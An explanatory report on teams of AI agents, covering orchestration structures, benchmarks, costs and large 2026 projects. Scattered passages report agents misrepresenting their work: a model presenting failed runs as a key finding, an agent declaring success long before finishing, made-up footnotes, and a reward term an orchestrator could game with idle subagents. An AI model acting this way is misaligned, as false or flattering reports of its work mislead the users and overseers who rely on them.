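# Multi-agent orchestration: why teams of AI agents appeal for messy real-world work, and what they change for safety

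## What orchestration is and what makes a setting messy

Multi-agent orchestration means running several AI agents on one job, usually with one agent dividing the work and the others doing the parts. Some coding assistants and research tools already work this way. People who build these teams expect them to do better than a single agent on long, disorderly tasks, which make up much of office work. People who study AI safety expect the teams to be harder to oversee and responsibility for the result to be harder to assign. Both expectations could be right, and both depend on how the agents are connected and what information each one has.

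### Agents, tools and context windows

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning a step, acting, and reading the outcome before planning the next step. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs for the model, such as searching the web, querying a database, sending an email or running a command on a computer. The same software can hold back certain actions until a person approves them.

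Models read and write text in tokens, most of them a short word or a piece of a longer one. Tokens are also the usual measure of what a model costs to run. A model can consider only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is its context window. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, describes how agents work within this limit. After every step, the software adds the latest action and its result to the agent's history, and the model chooses its next action from that history. When the history outgrows the context window, the software cuts it. So an agent deep into a long job may no longer have access to the beginning of the job, unless it saved that material somewhere a tool can reach.

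The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a team's job, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part. The orchestrator and subagents may all run on the same model, but they are separate agents because each has its own context. They pass tasks and results to one another in handoffs, usually as shortened messages. An agent's trace is the record of its reasoning, messages and actions.

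### One job from request to report

Suppose a manufacturer has 40 suppliers, and a new rule bans a certain solvent from coated parts. A purchasing manager asks a team of agents which suppliers are in breach. The team's design follows the research feature that the AI company Anthropic built on its Claude models, as described in *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

The orchestrator starts with the manager's request, the text of the rule and the list of suppliers. It writes a plan and saves it outside its context window. Anthropic's lead agent does this too, because the software truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. The orchestrator then starts eight subagents and gives each five suppliers.

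The results depend a good deal on how the lead agent words the assignments. Anthropic found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

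The subagent responsible for suppliers 11 to 15 has only its instructions and the documents it opens, not the manager's original wording or the other seven subagents' findings. It opens supplier 12's certificate, which covers two of that company's three plants, and sends the orchestrator one line, without the certificate, saying that supplier 12 has a certificate and complies.

Meanwhile, the subagent handling suppliers 31 to 35 finds that supplier 33 buys coated brackets from supplier 12's third plant. Anyone who knew both facts would reopen supplier 12's file. But this subagent has no instruction to report on supplier 12 and no way to contact the agent that handled it. In the system Anthropic described, subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent waited for the whole batch to finish and could not steer them while they ran.

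The orchestrator combines the eight summaries. It could send out a second round of subagents if it found a gap, but the line on supplier 12 shows none. A last agent attaches a source to each claim in the draft and correctly confirms that supplier 12 has a certificate. The manager receives a report that names four offenders but not supplier 12.

The traces contain all the evidence of the mistake, and an auditor who opened the right two would find it quickly, but the manager has no particular reason to open any. A single agent working through all 40 files could have connected the two facts if supplier 12's certificate was still in its context window when it reached supplier 33. Kim and colleagues describe the choice as one between a single agent that keeps an unbroken history and a team that explores more widely but has to compress what it learns into messages.

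### Who can send messages to whom

The supplier team has a centralised communication structure. Every message runs between the orchestrator and a subagent, so with eight subagents there are eight channels. The orchestrator can question a result, send it back or overrule it, and any error it misses goes into the report.

Kim and colleagues compare this structure with three others. In an independent structure, the subagents don't communicate with one another, and a collector only joins their outputs together at the end. For the same job, eight agents would each check five suppliers, and a program would paste the eight lists into one document. Kim and colleagues deliberately left cross-checking and voting out of the version they tested, to isolate the effect of parallel work.

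A decentralised structure has no orchestrator. Every agent can write to every other, so eight agents form 28 pairs, and they exchange arguments in rounds until they reach a consensus. This structure would suit a different part of the job, where the agents might all read an ambiguous clause of the rule and debate whether it covers spare parts.

A hybrid structure keeps the orchestrator and adds a few direct channels between subagents. With such a channel, the agent that found supplier 33's brackets could have alerted the agent that had cleared supplier 12, but only if it recognised that the finding was relevant to the other agent's work.

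Real teams are less tidy than these diagrams. For Reid and colleagues, a link is any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both read and write. If the eight subagents save their notes in a shared folder, they can influence each other through it, even if the designer never drew that link.

### One operator or several owners

In the example so far, one company runs every agent and can rewrite their instructions, read all their traces and switch them all off. Now suppose a subagent emails supplier 22 to ask for a certificate, and supplier 22's customer-service agent writes the reply. The two agents affect each other's behaviour, but nobody assigned them a common task and no single operator controls both.

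Reid and colleagues sort such cases by the minimum common governance the agents can rely on. One organisation may govern all the agents. Several organisations may put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. Agents may also meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. "Team" is best kept for agents that one operator runs on one job, because many remedies that work for a team depend on an operator who can reach every member.

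Designed teams of agents were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that organisations had many agents but seldom connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding, where commercial agents start workers to handle subtasks in parallel. Customer-service systems often pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but little can get lost because the specialist receives the whole original context and often only one agent is active at a time.

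Agents were already coming into unplanned contact, though. Agents that work for different employees can run into each other in a shared document, calendar or codebase, and consumers' personal agents have started to turn up as "users" of company services. These findings suggest that a company can have a multi-agent problem without having set up a team of agents, but they come from conversations with a selection of firms and can't reliably show how common such contact is.

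### What makes a setting messy

A setting is messy when the work takes a long time, information is missing, conditions change along the way, the job requires many tools and permissions, other people or agents are acting at the same time, and no automatic test can show whether the result is right. These features vary by degree and need not all be present. The supplier job has all of them. Suppliers take days to answer, some certificates do not exist, and the regulator may publish new guidance halfway through. The agents need access to email, a purchasing database and perhaps a dozen supplier portals. The suppliers have an interest in looking compliant, and nobody has a list of the true offenders to check the results against.

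Researchers' usual definition of an "agentic" task covers only part of this. Kim and colleagues require that later actions depend on earlier observations, that important information is hidden until the agent looks for it, and that the agent must revise its strategy as it learns. All six benchmarks in their study meet those conditions, but each still has a way to score the answer.

The lack of a test of success probably causes agents the most trouble. Reid and colleagues argue that agents do well in software engineering because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, which also gives developers a clean signal for training the models. Agents struggle most where checking is slow or impossible. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. In long-range planning, nobody can say what the best plan would have been, and early errors compound with each later step.

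Length alone is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report on tests with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long stretches of unaided play and has an enormous number of possible sequences of decisions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting. The game is not trivial, but its rules stay fixed and a win is unmistakable.

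METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure messiness in its 2025 paper on time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, often one half, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR rated its tasks on sixteen properties, including whether the environment changes during the work and whether a mistake is irreversible. Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, but their performance improved over time at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. The models in that study are long out of date, and most of its tasks were less messy than ordinary office work.

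In more recent measurements, agents do real work and people judge the output, because a benchmark that has to run quickly and automatically can contain only clean, closed tasks, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a costly benchmark of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The essay also cites a METR result that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures when the work required an agent to look at a screen and operate it. A five-hour horizon would shrink to as little as three minutes. In the essay's own test, an agent asked to move a finished article from one website to another copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes.

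### How one agent does now

Any case for teams has to start from what one agent can do alone, which Epoch AI has measured on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt with no human help. Graders used a rubric based on how they would judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

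The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have earned the easier points. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. However, the testers had dropped a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time.

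*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further test of six newer models released by November. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do messy work to an employee's standard.

Agents score lower on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests, at 15.8%. Better supporting software accounts for some unknown part of the rise. The index counts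 only finished projects that a client would accept, while Epoch's rubric gives partial credit, so 15.8% and 65% can both be fair descriptions of agents at about this level.

Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models in Epoch's October test did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones that called for judgment, such as interpreting results. Hong and colleagues found that, in research planning, models could generate promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. More agents can supply more directions, but an orchestrator has to judge what its subagents send back, and it may well be weak at that if it runs on the same kind of model.

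## How splitting the work extends what agents can do

A team can outdo a single agent in four ways. Several context windows hold more material than one, and several agents can follow different leads at the same time. Each agent can have the tools, instructions and permissions that suit its part of the job. A second agent can also check the first one's work. Each of these helps with something that makes real-world work messy, but the evidence for them is uneven. The best-supported explanation of why teams do well is that they process much more text.

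### Anthropic's research system

The research feature behind the supplier example, which Anthropic described in June 2025, is still the standard case. The lead agent judges how much work each question needs. Anthropic had to write rough quotas into the lead agent's instructions because early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents. Each subagent assesses its search results and adjusts its next query before it reports to the lead agent.

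On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The team's advantage did not come from stronger models, since Sonnet 4 was the smaller of the two. One task was to find all the board members of the companies in the information technology sector of the S&P 500 share index. The team divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed to find them.

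Anthropic says teams of agents work because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well browsing agents find obscure facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. If the ratio was similar in the internal test, the 90.2% gain came with a nearly fourfold increase in tokens. Only experiments that give the team and the single agent the same token budget can separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more tokens.

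A single agent can't use four times as many tokens, though, because its history has to fit in one context window. So much of the gain seems to come from using more tokens than one window allows. This advantage is real but limited. BrowseComp is a search test, where more looking tends to find more, and extra tokens may help much less on a task that calls for judgment. A better model is another way to improve results, and Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

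### More material than one window holds

When one agent surveys a hundred companies, its context window fills up along the way, and the software summarises earlier material to make room. The summaries lose information, and the agent's later reasoning suffers, according to the announcement of agent teams from Kimi, the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot. A team can instead spread the material over its subagents' separate windows. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of Moonshot's models, calls this "context sharding", as opposed to truncation.

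Sharding can also lose information, as supplier 12's certificate showed. But with sharding, a subagent selects what to leave out while it still has access to the whole document, and the orchestrator can send another query.

Figures in the same report help separate the benefit of extra context from the other benefits of a team. Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp as a single agent with no context management. It scored 74.9% when the software cleared the history whenever the context overflowed and let the agent continue. As a team, which Moonshot calls a swarm, it scored 78.4%. Moonshot advertises the 17.8-point gain over the lowest figure, but a single agent with this crude reset gets 14.3 of those points. The team adds the other 3.5 and reaches the answer in fewer steps. On this benchmark, at least, the single agent was held back mainly by running out of context.

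A larger window would not necessarily solve the problem, because long jobs also split an agent's attention. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin, who works on teams of coding agents at the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a large task as a tree with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A single agent has to work through the whole tree while keeping the goal, its current position and the details of the current leaf in context. It can lose sight of the goal while concentrating on the leaf, or do the leaf badly while keeping track of the goal. Cursor's teams divide the work between planner agents, which never write code, and worker agents, which never plan.

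Lin suspects that this division, more than parallel work, explains why the teams can grow so large. Nobody has measured that directly, but Cursor's early failures are consistent with this. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recounts first asking Claude Opus 4.5 to build a web browser by itself. The model lost track of what it was doing and often stopped and announced success long before it was finished, though it could still write good code in small pieces.

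### Many leads at once

In messy work, nobody knows at the start which source holds the missing fact. A single agent picks a lead, and what it finds there influences where it looks next. Subagents that start with separate contexts don't build on one another's early guesses, and Anthropic gives this as one reason their investigations are more thorough.

Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut Anthropic's research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Moonshot tested its swarm of agents on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires gathering many separate items of information. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.7%, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. The swarm also reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. When the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent took about four times as long, while the swarm's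 time stayed low. Speed can also improve accuracy when conditions change during the work. For example, a price survey that takes two days may mix old prices with new ones, which is less likely in a survey that takes ten minutes.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment on whether agents search better when they cooperate, which is a separate question from whether many agents search faster than one. The agents looked for security flaws in open-source software. In one arrangement, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents received the same instructions to search 15 software projects, and they could choose where to look, talk on a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Both arrangements used the model Claude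 Mythos Preview.

The cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or roughly 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents had been told to concentrate on the core directories, and about half of the cooperating agents' 266 flaws were outside them. When Anthropic counted only the flaws inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The cooperating agents apparently did better largely because they were free to search where flaws were easiest to find. That freedom is useful in a real search, but independent agents could have it too.

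The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. The cooperating agents missed the other nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens and finding 266 flaws of their own. If those 21 are a fair sample of the flaws in the core code, the cooperating agents found a little over half of the flaws there. The true share is probably lower, because two searches are most likely to agree on the flaws that are easy to find.

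This matters for any search without a list of right answers. A count of 266 is not enough to estimate how much is left to find, but the overlap between two differently organised searches gives at least a rough idea. If the second search mostly repeats the first, there may be little left, and if it keeps turning up new items, there is probably a lot. A company that has paid for one large search may learn more from a small search of another kind than from running the large one for longer.

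The choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents were organized. When Anthropic ran the cooperative search with Claude Opus 4.8, the agents found 41 flaws.

### Different tools for different parts

A single agent doing a whole messy job must have every tool and permission the job needs, and must pick the right tool at every step. A team can divide the tools and permissions among its agents. In the supplier job, the subagents that read certificates don't need to send email, and the one that writes to suppliers doesn't need to change the purchasing database.

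*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, describes a subagent by the role, underlying model, tools and local context that the orchestrator gives it when creating it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding system whose subagents originally had the same tools as the main agent. In the later design, a subagent that explores code can read files but not change them, and only the main agent can edit the shared to-do list, since several agents editing it at once could leave it inconsistent. Each subagent also has a step limit.

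Using different models for different roles can save a lot of money. In the summer of 2026, Cursor had teams of agents rebuild a database program. Lin reports that when GPT-5.5 served as both planner and worker, the workers cost $9,373. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the rest, the workers cost $411. Both teams eventually passed the full set of tests. According to Lin, a large task has few moments that need the strongest model, mostly when the planner divides the work and settles the design. After that, a cheaper model only has to follow detailed instructions.

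Agents can also specialise without being told to. In the search for security flaws, all 45 agents began with the same prompt, but they built their own tools and settled into particular kinds of search. Anthropic predicts that this specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. The near-equal cost per find in the core directories suggests that it had not yet done so.

Job titles by themselves seem to add little. Anthropic also had swarms spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms chose their own teams, some were told to form specific ones, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, and some had one agent acting as chief executive. All three versions did about equally badly. The games did not run at human speed, had inscrutable interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in this area and still need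 a lot of human direction.

### A second agent that checks

When no automatic test can show whether work is right, another agent's opinion is the nearest substitute. A fresh agent has some advantage over the one that did the work, because its context does not contain the reasoning that led to any mistakes. But how much it catches depends largely on what it can see. The last agent in the supplier team checked that the certificate existed. An agent with the certificate and a list of supplier 12's plants could have noticed that one plant was missing from the certificate.

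Cursor gave some reviewing agents the worker's full transcript, some only its output, and some only the codebase. It also ran reviewers on different models. According to Lin, no reviewer caught everything, but reviewers with different blind spots caught more together than any one did alone. He suspects that the stacked reviews did a lot to keep quality up over long runs, and points out that reviewing costs much less than the work under review. He does not give results for a team without reviewers, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit also depends on how correlated the reviewers' errors are, since two copies of one model reading the same transcript may well miss the same thing.

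A checker can also slow everyone down. Cursor's browser project had an "integrator" agent that inspected all work before it went into the shared code. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and Lin eventually removed it. Insisting on perfect code at every step also slowed the work, because many agents would rush to fix the same small error and interfere with each other. Cursor found it better to tolerate a low, steady rate of errors, and suggests a clean-up pass before release. That is reasonable in software, where errors often visibly break something, but errors in the supplier report would have been harder to notice.

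### What large teams built in 2026

The year's largest projects, most of them in software or mathematics, show how much a team of agents can do with these advantages and how much people still contribute.

In February, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most standard test suites. The team had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software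 made one of them choose another.

Carlini says he spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. He kept test output short so it would not fill the agents' context windows. When new features kept breaking old ones, he built automatic checks to prevent this.

Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents turned to Linux. Until then there had been plenty of separate failing tests, and each agent could take a different one. Linux was a single giant task. All 16 agents would hit the same bug, fix it and overwrite each other's fixes, so the extra 15 were no help. The team was stalled until Carlini found a way to split the work. He had GCC, an established compiler, handle a random selection of most of the files and left the rest to the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Different agents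 could then chase different bugs in different files.

The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the code it produces runs less efficiently than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off. Toward the end of the project, fixes and new features frequently broke existing ones, and Carlini's attempts to solve this problem mostly failed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, but thought that design and stewardship become more important once AI automates coding.

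Cursor's browser was much bigger. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported in January that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of code in about a week. A Cursor engineer told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. The first version of the team had no hierarchy, and agents claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes.

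Cursor's system worked better once it separated planners from workers. In the final design, one planner is responsible for the whole job and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and sends back a handoff with the result, its concerns, and any departures from the plan. Carlini's flat team may have avoided Cursor's early troubles because its failing tests already formed a list of separate jobs, so nobody had to plan them.

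Lin writes that the final system needed no intervention once it was running. The human work went into the instructions, which Cursor revised repeatedly. When told to implement web standards, the agents spent too much time on obscure features. They also paid too little attention to speed until Cursor explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits. Lin blames the original specification for the design of the first, simpler version of the browser, which could not be extended into a full one. He later called the project a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

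In July, Cursor tested a redesigned team on a cleaner task. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored the results with a test suite the agents did not know about, which ran millions of database queries with known answers. After four hours, the redesigned teams scored between 73% and 85%, while the old teams, using the same models, scored between 11% and 77%. All the redesigned teams eventually reached 100%, at costs from $1,339 to $10,565.

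Lin's comparison is good evidence that organisation matters, since the models stayed the same. One of the old teams had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The redesigned version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. People had worked out the new rules, built a version-control system fast enough for the agents, and read through the finished code for signs of cheating. The experiment can't show that a team was necessary, though. Cursor also ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 alone, but it graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

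The newest of the large projects is in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, a proof that a computer can check step by step. Dozens of agents wrote it. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model had reproduced a formal proof with general tools and a shared database. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents did not have to find the first proof. Anthropic's staff also built the system the agents worked in, including several layers of safety controls.

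All of these projects were long, and some were enormous, but each had a test suite, a working reference program or a proof checker that could reliably show whether a piece of work was right. The fantasy games had no such check, and adding agents and clarifying their roles did not fix them. Another Cursor project, which replaced the framework under part of the company's own product, is closer to everyday work. It took over three weeks, added about 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The new code passed the automatic checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic increases in capability. The year's projects don't settle that question, because they mostly test teams on the work that is easiest to divide and check.

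### Training models to delegate

In most of these systems, people told the agents how to work as a team. Moonshot instead trained a model to decide when to delegate. It used a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

*Kimi K2.5* explains that training a whole team at once is hard because it is unclear which agents deserve credit for the result. Some subagents may do poorly even when the final answer is right, or do well even when it is wrong. Moonshot therefore trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator learns to use their reports much as it would learn to use any other tool's output. To save computing power, training begins with small subagents and moves on to larger ones.

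The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. But an orchestrator could collect that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

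Moonshot also limits how long the orchestrator can take, using a measure called critical steps. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + longest subagent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents, which then need 10, 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator instead divides the same 70 steps of work into 18, 18, 17 and 17, the stage counts as 19. Starting more subagents lowers the count only if it shortens the longest part. The training tasks include no instruction to delegate, but many are so broad that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limit.

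The trained swarm scored 58.3% on Moonshot's own benchmark of large jobs, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words. The same model working as a single agent scored 41.6%. Moonshot designed those tasks to favor splitting the work, so the gap probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work. At launch, the swarm could run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. By August 2026, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page listed limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and the service ran on the newer Kimi K3. Users no longer design the team, but Moonshot's researchers still choose the training tasks and decide what to reward.

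Other companies may train their models in similar ways, but they have published less about it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found that Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system in its collection whose developer had disclosed this kind of training for an orchestrator. The survey had only product material on OpenAI's Codex, which also runs coding agents in parallel.

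Even less is known about training for the subagent's role. Moonshot does not train its subagents while it trains the orchestrator. Subagents may not need much special training, since they take an instruction and return a result, as an agent does when a person gives it a task. Lin notes that the models in Cursor's browser project worked as planners and workers without explicit training for those roles. He has since suggested training agents to write better notes for the agents that come after them, rewarding them when those notes help.

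This kind of teamwork is probably the easiest for today's models. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They do worse as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and nobody clearly in charge.

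## What coordination costs, and when one agent does better

A single agent keeps its whole history in view, while agents in a team have separate context windows and know one another's work only through messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". Part of the loss is information that messages leave out, like the third plant missing from the summary on supplier 12. The rest is effort, because agents spend tokens on writing, reading and reconciling messages when a single agent could spend them on the task.

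### Decisions that never reach a message

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a problem that is less obvious than missing facts and harder to fix. Yan, who works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the example of a team of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that flies up and down. The first misunderstands and draws something like Super Mario, and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

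Sending both subagents the full original request would reduce the misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still clash in style, because each subagent has to choose a style without seeing the other's choice. Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share their full traces, because single messages leave too much out. Agents also make implicit decisions with every action, and these conflict when the agents can't see one another's work. He concluded that builders should default to one agent working sequentially. For very long jobs, he suggested adding a model that compresses the agent's history into its key events and decisions.

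The argument applies much more to writing than to reading, because two subagents that write halves of one program have hundreds of choices to reconcile, while two that read different certificates have few. Yan pointed out that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, at the time used subagents only to answer questions and never to write code in parallel. He offered examples and experience but no measurements.

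### Six benchmarks at equal budgets

It is hard to compare a team fairly with a single agent because the team usually uses more tokens. Kim and colleagues gave both the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. In a study first published in December 2025 and later revised, they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, running each model as a single agent and in each of the four team structures. Anthropic retired one of the models before the last two benchmarks were run, which left 260 configurations.

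The table shows the single agent's average score on each benchmark and how far two kinds of team scored above or below it, as a percentage of that average.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
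| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all six benchmarks, the teams scored 0.3% below the single agent on average, but that average is a poor guide to any particular job. Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and Workbench (+5.6%). Independent teams did worst of the four structures on five of the six benchmarks, and errors multiplied most in their traces.

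The traces suggest why the results differ so much. In a financial analysis, one agent can research regulatory news, a second the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, and each can start without the others' findings. A single agent researched these topics one after another and ran out of budget before it had gone far into any of them.

A PlanCraft task consists of steps that must be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages. Even the hybrid, the best team structure for these tasks, scored 39.1% below the single agent.

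More agents also need more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is greater than one, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, while a single agent averaged 7.2. On a fixed budget, more turns means each must be shorter, and Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. The fixed budget contributes to that limit as much as the teams do. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

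### How far to trust the 45% rule

The study's most quoted finding is that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to bring diminishing or negative returns. A plausible reason is that a strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the team still needs just as much coordination.

The statistics don't fully support Kim and colleagues' description of this as their most robust result. The coefficient in their model that expresses falling returns from extra agents fails the strictest check, which treats results from the same benchmark as related. Another coefficient passes, but it only means that every structure does better on tasks where a single agent does well. The 45% figure comes from dividing one coefficient by another, and the first of these is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

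The 45% threshold doesn't cleanly separate the benchmarks where teams helped from those where they hurt. Decentralised teams beat the single agent on Workbench, where it scored 62.9%, and centralised teams did much worse than it on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34.4%. The rule did match the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two coding benchmarks. A single-agent score above 45% is a reasonable warning sign, but whether the work can be divided seems to matter more.

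The full model predicts scores only moderately well, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's strength, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little. The full model is better at ranking structures, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, and the model predicted scores poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

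The larger limitation of Kim and colleagues' study is its token budget. A single agent had 4,800 tokens for its reasoning, or about 3,600 words, and a team of four had to share the same amount. Anthropic's lead agent, by comparison, could work with 200,000 tokens before the software cut anything. A single agent in the study was unlikely to fill its context window with its own reasoning, so the teams had little chance to show their main advantage. The study is therefore good evidence about short tasks, but it doesn't tell us much about jobs that last for days.

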